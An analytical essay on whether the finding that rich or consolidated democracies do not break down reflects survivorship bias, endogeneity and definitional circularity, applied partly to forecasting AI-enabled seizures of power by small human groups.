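# Survivorship and endogeneity in the finding that consolidated democracies do not fall

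## The claim and four explanations for it

The link between wealth and the survival of democracy is one of the best-known findings in comparative politics. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset proposed in 1959 that the richer a nation is, the better its chances of keeping a democratic government. Researchers later collected data on most of the world's countries and found that democracies almost never turn into dictatorships if they are rich or have held elections for many decades. Forecasters can now use this finding when they judge whether a rich democracy is in danger, whether from an ambitious president or from a small group with powerful artificial intelligence, by starting from the fact that hardly any similar country has ever fallen.

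In most of this research, a democracy is a regime that fills its executive and legislature through contested elections that incumbents can lose. Breakdown, or the fall of a democracy, is its replacement by a dictatorship, whether by soldiers or by an elected leader. A government can also pack the courts or harass its opponents without ending contested elections. Political scientists call such a decline in the quality of democracy backsliding, and it may or may not end in breakdown.

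The claim about survival comes in two forms. The first is that no rich democracy has fallen. *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi 1997) studied 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 and reported that "no democracy ever fell" in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. It called democracy in rich countries "impregnable". The second form is that no consolidated democracy has fallen. A consolidated democracy is said to face little or no risk of breakdown, usually on the evidence of a long run of elections. Scholars dispute whether anyone can recognise consolidation in advance. Most of the oldest democracies are also rich, so the evidence for both forms comes largely from the same countries, and citing both adds less support than it seems to.

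Newer data have changed the claim from "no" democracies falling above the Argentine income level to "almost no". Brownlee and Miao's *Why Democracies Survive* (2022), which covers 1920 to 2019, describes democracy above that level as "nearly impregnable—although not invincible". Its exceptions are Turkey and the Maldives.

### From a clean record to a forecast

Applied to AI, the argument from the record has five steps:

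1. No rich (or consolidated) democracy has broken down, or almost none has.
2. The chance that such a democracy breaks down in any given year is therefore close to zero.
3. The United States, or whichever country is in question, is such a democracy.
4. An AI-enabled seizure of power, in which a person or small group relies on advanced AI to take over the state, would be one way for that democracy to break down. Its chance cannot exceed the chance of breakdown from all causes.
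5. An AI-enabled seizure of power in that country is therefore very unlikely.

Political scientists have publicly defended the first three steps. In August 2020, before the US presidential election, Andrew Little wrote that major backsliding in the United States would "almost certainly not happen", because the countries where it had happened were far poorer and had not been consolidated democracies for nearly as long. The blog post *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US* quotes Little's remark along with a calculation by Adam Przeworski, co-author of the 1997 article, who put the probability that one side would refuse to respect an American election result at 1 in 1.8 million. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, used data on countries since the nineteenth century to estimate the risk of breakdown from income, democratic history and other traits. He also found the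 American risk "extremely low", far below that of any democracy that has failed.

Estimates of a risk "close to zero" vary widely. Brownlee and Miao estimate that an average electoral democracy with an income of $20,000 per person has a 97 percent chance of lasting another twenty years, which implies a risk of about 0.15 percent a year, or 1 in 650. In a diary entry of February 2025, Przeworski put the chance of an American breakdown at 1 in 1.8 million "country-years, zero" (*Two days in Adam Przeworski's Diary*, 2025). The two estimates need not agree, because the United States is much richer than $20,000 per person and Przeworski's model also takes account of its 23 changes of party in the presidency, but they differ by a factor of more than two thousand. Przeworski had earlier given the same figure per election rather than per year, a fourfold difference for a country that elects a president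 every four years. Breakdown is so unlikely under either version that nobody could tell from experience which is right.

Treisman warns that such a forecast holds only if current trends and mechanisms persist. Przeworski went further, writing in the same diary entry that neither the theory nor the statistics "equip me to understand the events" then under way in Washington. The essay *Democratic Resilience in the United States* describes the country as by far the wealthiest to have faced a serious threat of breakdown, so very few historical cases closely resemble it.

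Steps 4 and 5 apply the argument to AI. Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups at the research institute Forethought, also starts from the historical record. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), he takes it to show that mature democracies resist military coups well and takeovers by their own leaders less well, then argues that AI could raise the danger. Step 4 is arithmetically sound, since a part cannot be larger than the whole. But the total risk in step 2 comes from years when nobody had AI able to help with a coup, so it need not be an upper limit on a risk that did not exist then.

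### How researchers count survival

Researchers measure the survival of democracies in country-years, each of which is one country observed for one year. They divide the number of breakdowns by the number of country-years in which democracies were exposed to breakdown. This gives the annual risk, or hazard, which is the chance that a democracy still standing at the start of a year falls during it. In Przeworski and Limongi's data, democracies of all income levels fell 39 times in 1,611 country-years, an annual risk of 2.4 percent. A democracy that faced this risk every year would have an expected life of about 41 years (one divided by the annual risk) and only a 29 percent chance of lasting 50 years.

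Those 39 breakdowns came from 101 democratic regimes. The other 62 were still standing when the data ended, in most cases in 1990. Statisticians call such cases censored because the data show only that they had lasted until then, so they can't be treated as democracies that never fall. Venezuela was one of them. It had been a democracy for decades in 1990, but by 2020 it was widely regarded as authoritarian, as Davidson recounts on AXRP.

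Survivorship bias is the error of judging risk from the cases that lasted while overlooking those that did not. A study's starting date can produce it. Przeworski and Limongi note that most of the democracies that appeared in Eastern Europe after the First World War collapsed after their first election. A dataset that starts in 1950 contains none of them. A reader who looked only at the old democracies in such a dataset would see those that survived the interwar years and miss much of what happened to the others.

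Endogeneity is a different problem. A supposed cause of democratic survival is endogenous if survival produces it or if some third factor produces both. Treisman gives the example of surveys, which may find more support for democracy in countries where it has lasted, though lasting democracy is likely to foster that support. We can't tell from the correlation alone which came first. The same doubt applies to wealth, since stable government may help a country grow rich, or some older feature of a society may have made it both rich and stable.

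Przeworski and Limongi do not use "endogenous" in its statistical sense. In the theory they call "endogenous", economic development produces democracy by bringing down dictatorships. In the theory they call "exogenous", democracies arise for reasons unrelated to development, and development then sustains them. Boix and Stokes, who later challenged the article, define both terms the same way. Przeworski and Limongi favor the exogenous theory, but their conclusion is about when wealth matters in the life of a regime, and it does not establish that wealth is exogenous in the statistical sense.

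### Definition, chance, sorting and cause

Four things, alone or in combination, can explain why no democracy in a group has fallen: the definition of the group, chance, sorting, and a factor that actually makes democracies safer. They have very different consequences for step 2.

The finding may be true by definition, which is the easiest of the four explanations to miss. If "consolidated" means "faces no risk of breakdown", any democracy that falls was not consolidated, so the claim is true but cannot be used to forecast anything. Coding rules can unintentionally have a similar effect. Przeworski and Limongi classify a country as a dictatorship if its rulers have won more than two terms and have never yet lost an election. An elected government that entrenches itself before its first defeat is therefore never counted as a democracy, and its entrenchment is not counted as a democratic breakdown.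 They also record regimes at the end of each year, so their data omit a democracy that begins and ends within a single year, as the Dominican Republic's did in 1963. In their table of early democracies, France has a question mark where a breakdown would be recorded, because of the Vichy regime that replaced the Third Republic in 1940.

The choice of democracy measure also matters. According to Treisman, 42 percent of the world's countries were "free" in 2020 by the ratings of the American organisation Freedom House, while 66 percent were electoral democracies in 2019 by the Lexical Index, a database that records whether countries meet certain electoral tests. A stricter measure can reduce the number of recorded breakdowns by excluding shaky regimes that later collapse, but it can also increase the number by demoting countries for lapses that would not change their status under a looser measure.

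Chance can produce a record with no failures even where the risk is real. A democracy with a 1 percent risk of falling each year still has a 61 percent chance of lasting fifty years, so one country's survival for half a century is weak evidence that its risk is zero. The survival of many rich democracies is better evidence, but the income finding of 1997 rests on only 32 of them. Chance also plays a part when researchers choose a cut-off after looking at the data. The Argentine line is the income of the richest democracy that had fallen, so by definition none had fallen above it. The absence of failures above the line is still evidence, and its strength depends on how many democracies were above the line and for how long, but it would be stronger if the line had been fixed beforehand.

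Sorting is the decline in average risk that happens because fragile democracies fail early and leave sturdier ones behind. Suppose that 100 democracies start in the same year. Half are fragile and face a 5 percent risk of breakdown every year, while the other half face no risk. Countries never switch groups, and democracies that fall never return.

| Years since the start | Fragile democracies standing (expected) | Sturdy democracies standing | Average annual risk |
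|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 29.9 | 50 | 1.9% |
| 25 | 13.9 | 50 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 3.8 | 50 | 0.36% |

The average risk drops to about a seventh of its initial value, though no country has become safer. Each remaining fragile democracy still faces a 5 percent risk, but fragile democracies make up a smaller share of the survivors. An observer who arrived in year 50 and did not know about the 46 or so failures might wrongly conclude that democracies grow safer with age, or that a newly founded one should expect a risk of 0.36 percent, when the correct figure is about seven times higher.

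The observer would still be right to think that the survivors are sturdier as a group than the original hundred. At the start, a democracy picked at random had a 50 percent chance of being fragile; in year 50 that chance is about 7 percent. The low average risk correctly describes the group, even though it results from selection, and a survivor picked at random is unlikely to fall. But 0.36 percent is not the risk of any country in the example, since each faces either 5 percent or zero, and surviving has not made the few remaining fragile democracies any safer. *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* (Svolik 2008) builds a statistical model around the distinction between democracies that survive because they are consolidated and those that survive because of favorable circumstances.

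An analyst who assumes that every democracy in the example faces the same constant risk will estimate a rate that is too low for the young democracies and too high for the old ones. Over the fifty years, about 46 breakdowns occur in some 3,420 country-years, which gives 1.3 percent a year.

The fourth explanation is that wealth or age causes a democracy to be safer than it would otherwise be. Przeworski and Limongi suggest one way wealth could do this, which is that a person who already has a comfortable share of a rich economy gains less from seizing all of it, and loses more if the fight destroys part of it, than a person in a poor one. Age might work through habit, as parties that have lost and returned to office learn that defeat is temporary. If wealth is a cause, a democracy becomes safer as it grows richer and less safe if it loses its wealth. Under pure sorting, these changes would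 not affect a democracy's risk, which is fixed from the start and only becomes apparent over time.

Sorting and causation can also operate together, as in the 1997 account, where wealth causes the sorting. Democracies appear at every level of income but fall in poor countries and last in rich ones, so history "gradually accumulates wealthy democracies". The same accumulation would occur if some older trait made certain countries rich and their democracies hard to overthrow, in which case extra income alone would not protect a democracy. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2007) raise this objection in *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* and deny that income causes democracies to consolidate.

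## What it means to call a democracy consolidated

To test whether consolidated democracies fall, a researcher needs a list of them drawn up before anyone knows which ones survived. Political scientists proposed most of the criteria for such a list in the 1990s, when dozens of countries had recently left dictatorship and they wanted to know which of the new democracies would last. They never agreed on what "consolidation" meant. Schedler (1998), in *What Is Democratic Consolidation?*, found five uses of the term: avoiding breakdown, preventing erosion, organizing a democracy's institutions, completing a partial democracy, and deepening a complete one.

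Only the first of these is directly about breakdown. Erosion is another word for backsliding, and the remaining uses concern how complete or how good a democracy is. A country with weak parties and corrupt courts may be unconsolidated in one of those senses without any danger of a coup. Similarly, a scholar who calls a country consolidated may only be praising its institutions, not predicting that its democracy will survive.

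### The main definitions

In the best-known definition, from Juan Linz and Alfred Stepan's *Toward Consolidated Democracies* (1996), a democracy is consolidated when it has become "the only game in town". Their definition has three parts. Behaviorally, no significant group seriously tries to overthrow the regime or to secede by violence. Attitudinally, an overwhelming majority believes, even in a severe political or economic crisis, that any further change must come through democratic procedures. Constitutionally, everyone in politics has grown used to settling conflicts by established rules, and attempts to break those rules are likely to fail and to harm those who break them. Linz and Stepan also set three preconditions: a functioning state, a completed transition from dictatorship, and rulers who govern democratically.

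An observer can check some of this in advance, since coup attempts are usually public and surveys ask about attitudes. But nobody can see how a majority would behave in a severe crisis until one happens, and the claim that breaking the rules would probably fail already includes a prediction that democracy would survive the attempt. The condition that rulers govern democratically creates a different problem. Linz and Stepan hold that a regime is not a democracy if its elected executive infringes the constitution and the rights of minorities. In an incumbent takeover, an elected leader stays in power by undermining elections. A country in the early stages of a takeover would therefore stop being classified as a consolidated democracy before its democracy had broken down, and its eventual fall would not be counted as the fall of a consolidated democracy.

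In *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation* (1996), Linz and Stepan declared Spain, Portugal and Greece consolidated. All three have remained democracies in the thirty years since.

Huntington's two-turnover test, from *The Third Wave* (1991), is easier to apply. A democracy may count as consolidated if the party that wins the first election after the transition later loses one and hands over power, and the party that beat it then does the same. The reasoning is that by then two rival groups have shown that they will give up office when they lose, and voters have learned to change the rulers instead of the regime when things go wrong. Applying the test doesn't require knowing a country's future. It is also demanding. By Huntington's reckoning, the United States did not clearly pass until 1840, and Japan, which was widely regarded as a democracy, had not had one real turnover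 by 1990.

Turnover tests misjudge countries such as Japan, where one party keeps winning fair elections for decades. Schedler (1997), in *Expected Stability*, thought this weakness decisive. The tests also misjudge presidential systems that forbid re-election, where the presidency may change hands at every election.

Schedler proposed to define consolidation as expected durability. A democracy is consolidated when observers judge that it will very probably survive or, in a phrase he takes from the political scientist J. Samuel Valenzuela, "expect the democratic regime to last well into the foreseeable future". Under this definition, the fall of a consolidated democracy is unlikely but not paradoxical, because a high probability of survival always leaves some chance of breakdown. Schedler admits that the definition does not settle how high the probability must be, whose expectations count,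 what to do when observers disagree, or what observers should assume about future conditions. He regards the probability as a matter of perception, with no objective value.

Defining a consolidated democracy as one that is expected to last avoids the circularity of calling consolidated whatever has lasted. But under this definition, calling a country consolidated gives no further reason to expect its democracy to last. That expectation must rest on other grounds, such as income or past elections, and the argument from the record is only as good as those grounds.

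### O'Donnell's objection and the reply

The Argentine political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell attacked the idea of consolidation in "Illusions about Consolidation". In the longer version, *Another Institutionalization* (1996), he argued that no theory explained why or how a new democracy with regular fair elections would go on to "complete" its institutions. He suspected that calling a democracy consolidated might mean only that its institutions had taken a form that scholars expected and approved of. He pointed out that patronage and personal favors were widespread in the politics of Italy, Japan and India, so their institutions did not work as the formal rules said they should. By the usual criteria, all three should have counted as unconsolidated. Yet scholars either listed them as consolidated or left them off the list of doubtful cases, apparently because these democracies had lasted.

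O'Donnell's main target was a book on southern Europe edited by Richard Gunther, Nikiforos Diamandouros and Hans-Jürgen Puhle. It listed five signs that a regime might be consolidated: former rivals had alternated in power; support for the regime had held up in extreme economic hardship; the state had defeated and punished a few well-placed rebels; the regime had stayed stable while its party system was transformed; and no significant party or movement opposed the system. The editors thought these signs helped distinguish Spain, Portugal, Greece and Italy from the unconsolidated democracies of Latin America.

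O'Donnell applied these criteria to Latin America and found that they did not distinguish its democracies from those of southern Europe. Governments had changed hands peacefully as often in Latin America as in southern Europe. Argentina, Brazil and Bolivia had stayed democratic through far deeper recessions and four-digit inflation. The punishment of rebels was patchy in both regions. Party systems in Bolivia, Brazil and Ecuador had changed as radically as Italy's, and neither set of democracies had parties opposed to the system. He remarked that if consolidation meant surviving severe tests, the Latin American democracies might be the more consolidated ones.

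In *O'Donnell's "Illusions"*, Gunther, Diamandouros and Puhle (1996) answered that O'Donnell had misread them. According to a summary on the blog Monotonous Menagerie (2011), they denied ever having used the first four signs as indicators of consolidation, which leaves only the absence of a significant party or movement opposed to the system. They had some grounds for this on alternation, since O'Donnell himself noted that their book refused to make it a requirement, but the same page also listed it among the things that "may constitute evidence" of consolidation.

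Gunther and his colleagues defined consolidation as substantial support for democratic institutions and compliance with their rules, and counted a regime as sufficiently consolidated if it could survive serious challenges such as economic crises or terrorism. O'Donnell replied in *Illusions and Conceptual Flaws* (1996) that this made survival both part of the definition of consolidation and a consequence of it. He added that if every important group accepts a regime's rules, it is unsurprising that the regime is likely to last.

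That criticism is correct, but a definition based on acceptance need not be empty. If a researcher measures acceptance separately and before the crisis, it is an open question whether regimes with more of it survive more often. The definition becomes circular when the researcher infers acceptance from the regime's survival. O'Donnell's own terminology has the same problem. He preferred the word "polyarchy", the political theorist Robert Dahl's term for a regime with fair and inclusive elections and the freedoms they require. He added to Dahl's criteria a general expectation that fair elections will continue indefinitely. He then concluded that polyarchies are likely to endure as long as their elections are institutionalized, which is close to saying that regimes expected to last are likely to last.

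### How the outcome gets into the label

Hindsight can enter these judgments at several points, and each needs its own remedy.

Scholars may stop calling a democracy consolidated after it falls, which makes the claim that consolidated democracies survive true by definition. They can avoid this by dating each judgment and keeping the original record. Later revisions are legitimate if they come before the fall. For example, O'Donnell wrote in 1996 that Venezuela's institutions used to work roughly as their formal rules required but no longer did. His statement was a warning, but it would have had no value as one if he had written it twenty years later.

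Some tests also require a democracy to survive for years before it can pass. Two turnovers take at least three elections, so a democracy that collapses after its first election can never qualify. Of the 29 countries that Huntington counted as having held transition elections between 1974 and 1990, three had already lost their elected governments to coups and ten had not yet held another national election. Requiring a minimum age can badly distort a comparison, though it is not wrong in itself. Suppose that 100 democracies each face a 5 percent risk of breakdown every year and that power changes hands in every surviving one after four years and again after eight. About 66 would survive long enough to pass. Over their first twenty years, those 66 would appear to have an annual risk of only 2.7 percent, because the group excludes every democracy that fell in the first eight. Measured from the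 second turnover, their annual risk is still 5 percent. A fair study of the two-turnover test therefore has to measure survival from that point.

Survival enters in a third way, through the choice of cases. Gunther and his colleagues drew their signs of consolidation from four southern European democracies, all of which had survived. A researcher who looks only at survivors can list what they have in common but can't tell whether the failures had it too. O'Donnell's comparison with Latin America was useful for this reason, although most of his Latin American cases were still democracies in 1996. A full check would also need democracies that had fallen.

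Schedler found a related problem in definitions that require the absence of "serious challenges" to democracy. A failed coup can discredit its plotters and leave a democracy stronger, so whether it was a serious challenge depends on its consequences. A researcher who judges that it was not serious has in effect judged that democracy would survive, and then cites the absence of serious challenges as evidence for that judgment.

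### Judgments made before the outcome

Chile, Uruguay and Venezuela were among the longest-lived democracies in South America, and all three would have passed the two-turnover test. Chile returned to elected government in 1932, and an opposition candidate won the presidency in 1938 and again in 1952. In Uruguay, the Colorado Party lost power to the National Party in 1959 and regained it in 1967. Venezuela's two main parties had each handed the presidency to the other by 1974.

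| Country | Second turnover | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 1952 | Military coup in 1973 |
| Uruguay | 1967 | President closed parliament with army support in 1973 |
| Venezuela | 1974 | Elected government dismantled democracy in the 2000s |
| Peru | 1990 | President closed congress with army support in 1992 |
| Spain | None by 1990 | Still a democracy |
| Japan | None by 1990 | Still a democracy |

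Chile stayed democratic for 21 years after its second turnover and Uruguay for six. When Huntington devised his test, he already knew that both democracies had fallen, so these two cases are not true forecasts. He listed both countries among the few that had at least twenty years of democracy between the Second World War and the latest wave of transitions, and treated that experience as a favorable sign for their new democracies.

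Huntington assessed Venezuela's democracy before it eroded. The country had been through a long economic decline by 1989, and he wrote that the resulting frustration did not threaten its democracy, because Venezuelans were expressing it through legal protest, adaptation, resignation or emigration. He cited surveys suggesting that Venezuelans had become unhappy with their governments but were more committed to elections in 1983 than in 1973. Ulfelder (2010), in *Dilemmas of Democratic Consolidation*, cites Venezuela in the 2000s as an example of a "creeping coup", in which an elected government gradually dismantles the institutions that hold it to account. Huntington's reading may have been right for 1989 and for several years afterwards, but it was a poor guide to the twenty years after that.

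Peru is the hardest case for the two-turnover test, because it met the test just as Huntington was writing. Elected presidents had handed power to opponents in 1985 and 1990. In April 1992 Alberto Fujimori, who had won the 1990 election, shut down congress and dismissed the supreme court, which in O'Donnell's view abolished polyarchy. Thailand's democracy also fell, in a 2006 coup, after fifteen years and a peaceful transfer of power. Ulfelder notes that scholars had used both its duration and the transfer as markers of consolidation.

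These countries show that a democracy can pass the test and still fall, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens, because they were included in the table for having fallen. Huntington's own figures are closer to a fair sample. By the end of 1990, eight of his countries had held at least two national elections after the transition election, and six of the eight had passed the test. Peru, one of the six, lost its democracy within two years. That failure shows that passing doesn't make a democracy immune, but six cases are far too few to estimate a rate. Huntington claimed no more than this for his test, and he thought it would be "folly" to predict which countries would consolidate.

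Mistakes in the other direction are at least as common. In 1990 Spain had not passed the test and Japan had not come near it, yet both are still democracies. Huntington put Brazil and India in the group with the most severe problems, alongside Peru and the Philippines. He expected consolidation to be harder in eastern Europe and South Korea because their transitions had come late and owed more to outside influence. South Korea is still a democracy. By 2004 the pessimists looked clearly wrong about much of eastern Europe too. Schneider and Schmitter (2004) scored most central and eastern European countries as having reached the same high levels of consolidation as southern Europe and Latin America, in much less time. Merkel asked in 2008 whether the theory had failed. Assessments of the region have changed again since then, as Hungary's democracy has declined, so a scholar's answer to Merkel's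 question would have depended a good deal on the year.

Survival does not by itself prove the pessimists wrong. A democracy with a 3 percent risk of breakdown every year has a 40 percent chance of lasting thirty years, so some fragile democracies can be expected to survive that long. The pessimists' mistake was that they seldom said how large a risk they meant, which makes it impossible to tell whether their forecasts were bad or just unlucky.

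### The dispute over deconsolidation

In 2016, Roberto Foa and Yascha Mounk brought Linz and Stepan's attitudinal criterion under scrutiny by arguing that citizens of rich democracies were losing their attachment to democracy. Their most widely reproduced chart showed that young people were much less likely than their elders to say that living in a democracy was "essential". In *The End of the Consolidation Paradigm* (2017), a reply to their critics, they described the prevailing theory of consolidation as a one-way street, with a democracy permanently safe once it crosses some threshold, and argued that the evidence no longer justified that confidence.

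The critics mostly disputed the survey evidence. Erik Voeten, in *Are People Really Turning Away from Democracy?* (2017), pointed out that the chart counted only people who gave the highest answer on a ten-point scale. The gap between generations was much smaller when he compared average answers. Amy Alexander and Christian Welzel, in *The Myth of Deconsolidation* (2017), argued that Foa and Mounk had exaggerated the gap and mistaken the effects of age for a lasting change between generations. In *Is Western Democracy Backsliding?* (2017), Pippa Norris also questioned Foa and Mounk's reading of the surveys.

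Foa and Mounk oversimplified the older theory. Gunther and his colleagues had written that a consolidated democracy could "deconsolidate" and break down, and Schedler found that Linz and Stepan had also acknowledged this. But many people who cited the theory treated consolidation as permanent, and the claim that consolidated democracies do not fall depends on that reading.

Suppose, though, that Foa and Mounk had been entirely right about the surveys. It would still be unclear how much warning a fall in support gives. Surveys that Huntington collected allow a rough check, since we now know what happened in the countries concerned:

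- In West Germany in the early 1950s, more than a third of respondents said that if a new Nazi party tried to take over the country, they would either back it or not mind. In 1953 only half thought democracy was the best form of government for the country. The democracy lasted.
- In Spain, 85 percent called democracy the best political system in 1983. The democracy lasted.
- In Peru, 75 percent of a national sample chose democracy as the most desirable system in 1988. The president closed congress four years later.
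- In Venezuela, about a third of respondents in 1983 thought that conditions justified a coup, but only about 15 percent favored a specific alternative to democracy. An analyst could have found grounds in that one survey for either alarm or reassurance.

Anyone who ranked these countries by public support would have worried most about West Germany and far less about Peru. Huntington suspected that how support had developed also mattered. In West Germany it had grown over two decades as a new generation replaced the old, and he expected it to be hard to reverse. In Spain and Peru it had appeared almost at once, perhaps because people had quickly changed their minds, and he warned that they could change them back. His warning was sensible, but it applied equally to Spain, where democracy survived, and to Peru, where it did not.

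Four countries are too few to settle whether attitudes matter, and their citizens were not asked identical questions. Later studies have compared many more countries. Treisman reexamined the data from two major studies and found that the evidence that broad public support keeps democracies alive is far from firm. One difficulty is that a democracy's survival may itself increase support. Even if support and survival were reliably linked across many countries, a fall in support in one country would be a useful warning only if such falls usually came before breakdowns and were rare where democracy survived.

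### Consolidation as a hidden quality

In his 2008 article, Svolik assumes that each democracy standing at a given time is either consolidated or transitional, his term for a democracy of any age that still faces a risk of breakdown. Researchers cannot directly observe which it is, even when the democracy is old, but they can observe which democracies fell, when they fell, and what their economies and institutions were like. A statistical model can use this information to estimate the probability that a particular surviving democracy is consolidated.

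This removes the need for a turnover rule or a required number of years, and it uses the democracies that failed as well as those that lasted. Some circularity remains, because on Svolik's assumptions a democracy that falls must have been transitional, so the category still depends on the outcome. But the estimated probability need not depend on the outcome if the researcher publishes it beforehand. If countries with an estimated 95 percent probability of being consolidated later fell as often as those with a 50 percent probability, the model would be wrong, and relabeling the countries would not fix it.

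## The income finding of Przeworski and Limongi

A researcher can measure a country's income without knowing whether its democracy later fell, which gives income an advantage over consolidation as a predictor of survival. For their 1997 article, Przeworski and Limongi took income figures for 135 countries from the Penn World Tables, an international database, and classified every regime in those countries between 1950 and 1990 as a democracy or a dictatorship. They left out six countries that earned at least half of their income from oil. The sample contains 224 regimes, of which 101 were democracies and 123 dictatorships.

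The incomes are per person, in 1985 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. They range from $226 in Burma in 1950 to $18,095 in the United States in 1989. In 1990, Indonesia's income was about $2,000, Czechoslovakia's $4,100 and Spain's $9,600.

### Breakdowns by income

Przeworski and Limongi sorted the country-years of democracy by the country's income in the previous year and counted the breakdowns in each band.

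| Income per person | Country-years of democracy | Breakdowns | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% |
| $2,001–3,000 | 184 | 7 | 3.8% |
| $3,001–4,000 | 150 | 5 | 3.3% |
| $4,001–5,000 | 107 | 2 | 1.9% |
| $5,001–6,000 | 113 | 1 | 0.9% |
| $6,001–7,000 | 121 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Above $7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,611 | 39 | 2.4% |

The risk of breakdown falls with each higher income band. A democracy that always faced the risk of the lowest band would be expected to last eight years, compared with 30 years in the band just below $4,000. Above $4,000 there were 4 breakdowns in 960 country-years, and above $6,000 there was 1 in 740 country-years. If every democracy had faced the overall risk of 2.4 percent a year regardless of income, about 15 would have fallen in the 619 country-years above $7,000.

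The risk that a democracy falls declines with income in both old and new states. Below $2,000, democracies in countries that became independent after 1950 fell at a rate of 12 percent a year, twice the rate in older countries. Above $2,000, the two groups had almost the same risk, about 1.2 percent a year. The short histories of new states therefore can't explain the whole pattern, though they may explain part of it among the poorest.

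People usually quote the article's finding that 32 democracies spent a combined 736 years above an income of $6,055 and none fell, while 39 of the other 69 democracies did. This comparison is misleading because a democracy could join the 32 by surviving long enough to grow past that income. Austria, Belgium, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway all had incomes below $5,000 in 1950. If one of their democracies had collapsed in the early 1950s, it would have counted among the 69. The two-turnover test creates the same problem when researchers count the years before the second turnover.

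Counting country-years avoids this, because each year is classified by the country's income at the time. The contrast is still very large, with no breakdowns in 736 country-years above the line and 39 in about 875 at or below it, or 4.5 percent a year.

### Why most rich countries are democracies

Przeworski and Limongi asked why richer countries are more likely to be democracies. A statistical model using only a country's income correctly classifies 77 percent of country-years as democratic or not. To choose between the endogenous theory (development brings down dictatorships) and the exogenous one (development only helps democracies last), they estimated the annual probability, at each level of income, that a dictatorship becomes a democracy and that a democracy breaks down.

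The chance that a dictatorship becomes a democracy rises from 0.7 percent a year at incomes below $1,000 to 6.4 percent between $5,001 and $6,000, then drops to 3.3 percent above $7,000. Only 19 of the 123 dictatorships grew for a long period and passed $4,115, the income at which a country is as likely to be a democracy as a dictatorship. Some of these never fell, and the others fell at very different incomes. Przeworski and Limongi warned against crediting development with every transition in a country that had grown rich. If Taiwan's dictatorship had faced a 2 percent chance of ending each year for reasons unrelated to income, it would have had about a 50 percent chance of ending between 1961 and 1995.

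Przeworski and Limongi concluded that development preserves democracies but does not produce them. In that case, democracies accumulate in rich countries. Suppose that dictatorships everywhere have a 2 percent chance of becoming democracies each year, and that democracies face a 5 percent annual risk of breakdown in poor countries and none in rich ones. If every country starts as a dictatorship and none moves between the rich and poor groups, 64 percent of the rich countries will be democracies after 50 years and 87 percent after 100. Among the poor countries, the share will level off at 29 percent. An observer would find a strong correlation between wealth and democracy, even though wealth caused none of the transitions to democracy.

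If *a* is the annual chance that a dictatorship becomes a democracy and *d* is the annual risk that a democracy breaks down, the share of democracies tends toward *a* / (*a* + *d*). Przeworski and Limongi used this formula to calculate that democracies would eventually make up 96.1 percent of regimes in countries with incomes above $4,000. They put the annual risk of breakdown in these countries at "two in a thousand".

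These figures do not match Przeworski and Limongi's own table. Above $4,000, 4 democracies fell in 960 country-years, a risk of slightly more than four in a thousand. The two in a thousand and the 96.1 percent both come from the row for incomes above $5,000, where 2 democracies fell in 853 country-years. The correct long-run share above $4,000 is 92.7 percent. The error does little to weaken the argument about accumulation, but applying "two in a thousand" to all countries above $4,000 understates the recorded risk by slightly more than half.

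Boix and Stokes (2003), in *Endogenous Democratization*, rejected the conclusion that development does not produce democracies. They argued that if development brings down dictatorships at low and middle incomes, few will be left to fall at high incomes, so the small number of transitions there is weak evidence that development has no such effect. Above a per capita income of $7,000, there were 35 country-years of dictatorship and 644 of democracy. Their figures come from *Democracy and Development*, which Przeworski and Limongi published with Michael Alvarez and José Antonio Cheibub in 2000. Its second chapter, *Economic Development and Political Regimes*, extends the 1997 analysis to economic performance, social conditions and types of democratic institution.

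Boix and Stokes re-estimated the book's main model, which controls for growth, religion, colonial history and earlier breakdowns, among other things. They confirmed the book's result that higher income lowered the risk of democratic breakdown. Contrary to the book, they found that higher income also raised the chance of a transition to democracy.

### Economic crises

Rich democracies might have survived only because people in them rarely had an economic reason to revolt. Przeworski and Limongi tested this by looking at years after income per person had stopped growing or fallen. In those years 5.2 percent of democracies broke down, compared with 1.6 percent after years of growth. Longer spells of good or bad growth made no further difference.

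Poor democracies were especially vulnerable in crisis years. Among democracies with incomes below $2,000, 12 fell in 107 crisis years. Between $2,001 and $6,000, 6 fell in 120 crisis years. Above $6,055, according to the article's text, none fell in 252 crisis years.

That last number cannot be right. The article's table of growth and breakdown records only 136 crisis years for democracies above $6,000. Subtracting the 227 crisis years in the two poorer groups from the 363 at all incomes also gives 136. One democracy, Argentina's, fell in those years, at exactly the income that defines the threshold.

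At the middle group's 5 percent rate, 136 crisis years would have produced about seven breakdowns, and 252 would have produced about thirteen. The correction removes almost half of the evidence that rich democracies withstand recessions, but the remaining evidence is still substantial.

Another of the article's claims about growth is much weaker. Przeworski and Limongi wrote that a growing democracy below $1,000 is more likely to survive than a shrinking one between $1,000 and $2,000. In their table, the poorer, growing democracies fell 4 times in 49 country-years and the richer, shrinking ones fell 7 times in 84, or about 8 percent a year in both groups.

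### How wealth might protect a democracy

Przeworski and Limongi offered what they called an intuitive explanation. Each political group can accept election results and receive some share of the national income, or fight to establish a dictatorship. The winner takes all of the income, but the fighting destroys part of the economy.

They argued that fighting is less attractive in a rich country for two reasons. First, an extra dollar is worth less to people who already have many, so they gain less by going from a share of the income to all of it. Second, the damage takes longer to repair. A poor economy recovers quickly after a war because factories and machines are scarce and each new one adds a lot to output. In a rich economy each replacement adds less, so recovery is slower and the accumulated loss is greater.

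The claim that the gain from winning is smaller in rich countries needs a stronger assumption than it seems to. A group that receives half of the national income would double its income by winning, whether the country has $1,000 per person or $10,000, though it would gain ten times as many dollars in the richer country. Economists often assume that the value of income rises with its logarithm, so doubling a person's income is worth the same to them however much they start with. On that assumption, the gain from winning is equal in rich and poor countries. It is smaller in rich countries only if the value of an extra dollar falls faster than the logarithm implies.

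Boix and Stokes objected to the claim about repair. They argued that a would-be dictator cares about how much income he can seize, not how quickly the economy returns to its earlier path. Unless the value of extra income falls quickly as income rises, he has more to gain in a rich country. Slow repair does add to the losses from a fight, but it may not outweigh the gain from seizing an income many times larger.

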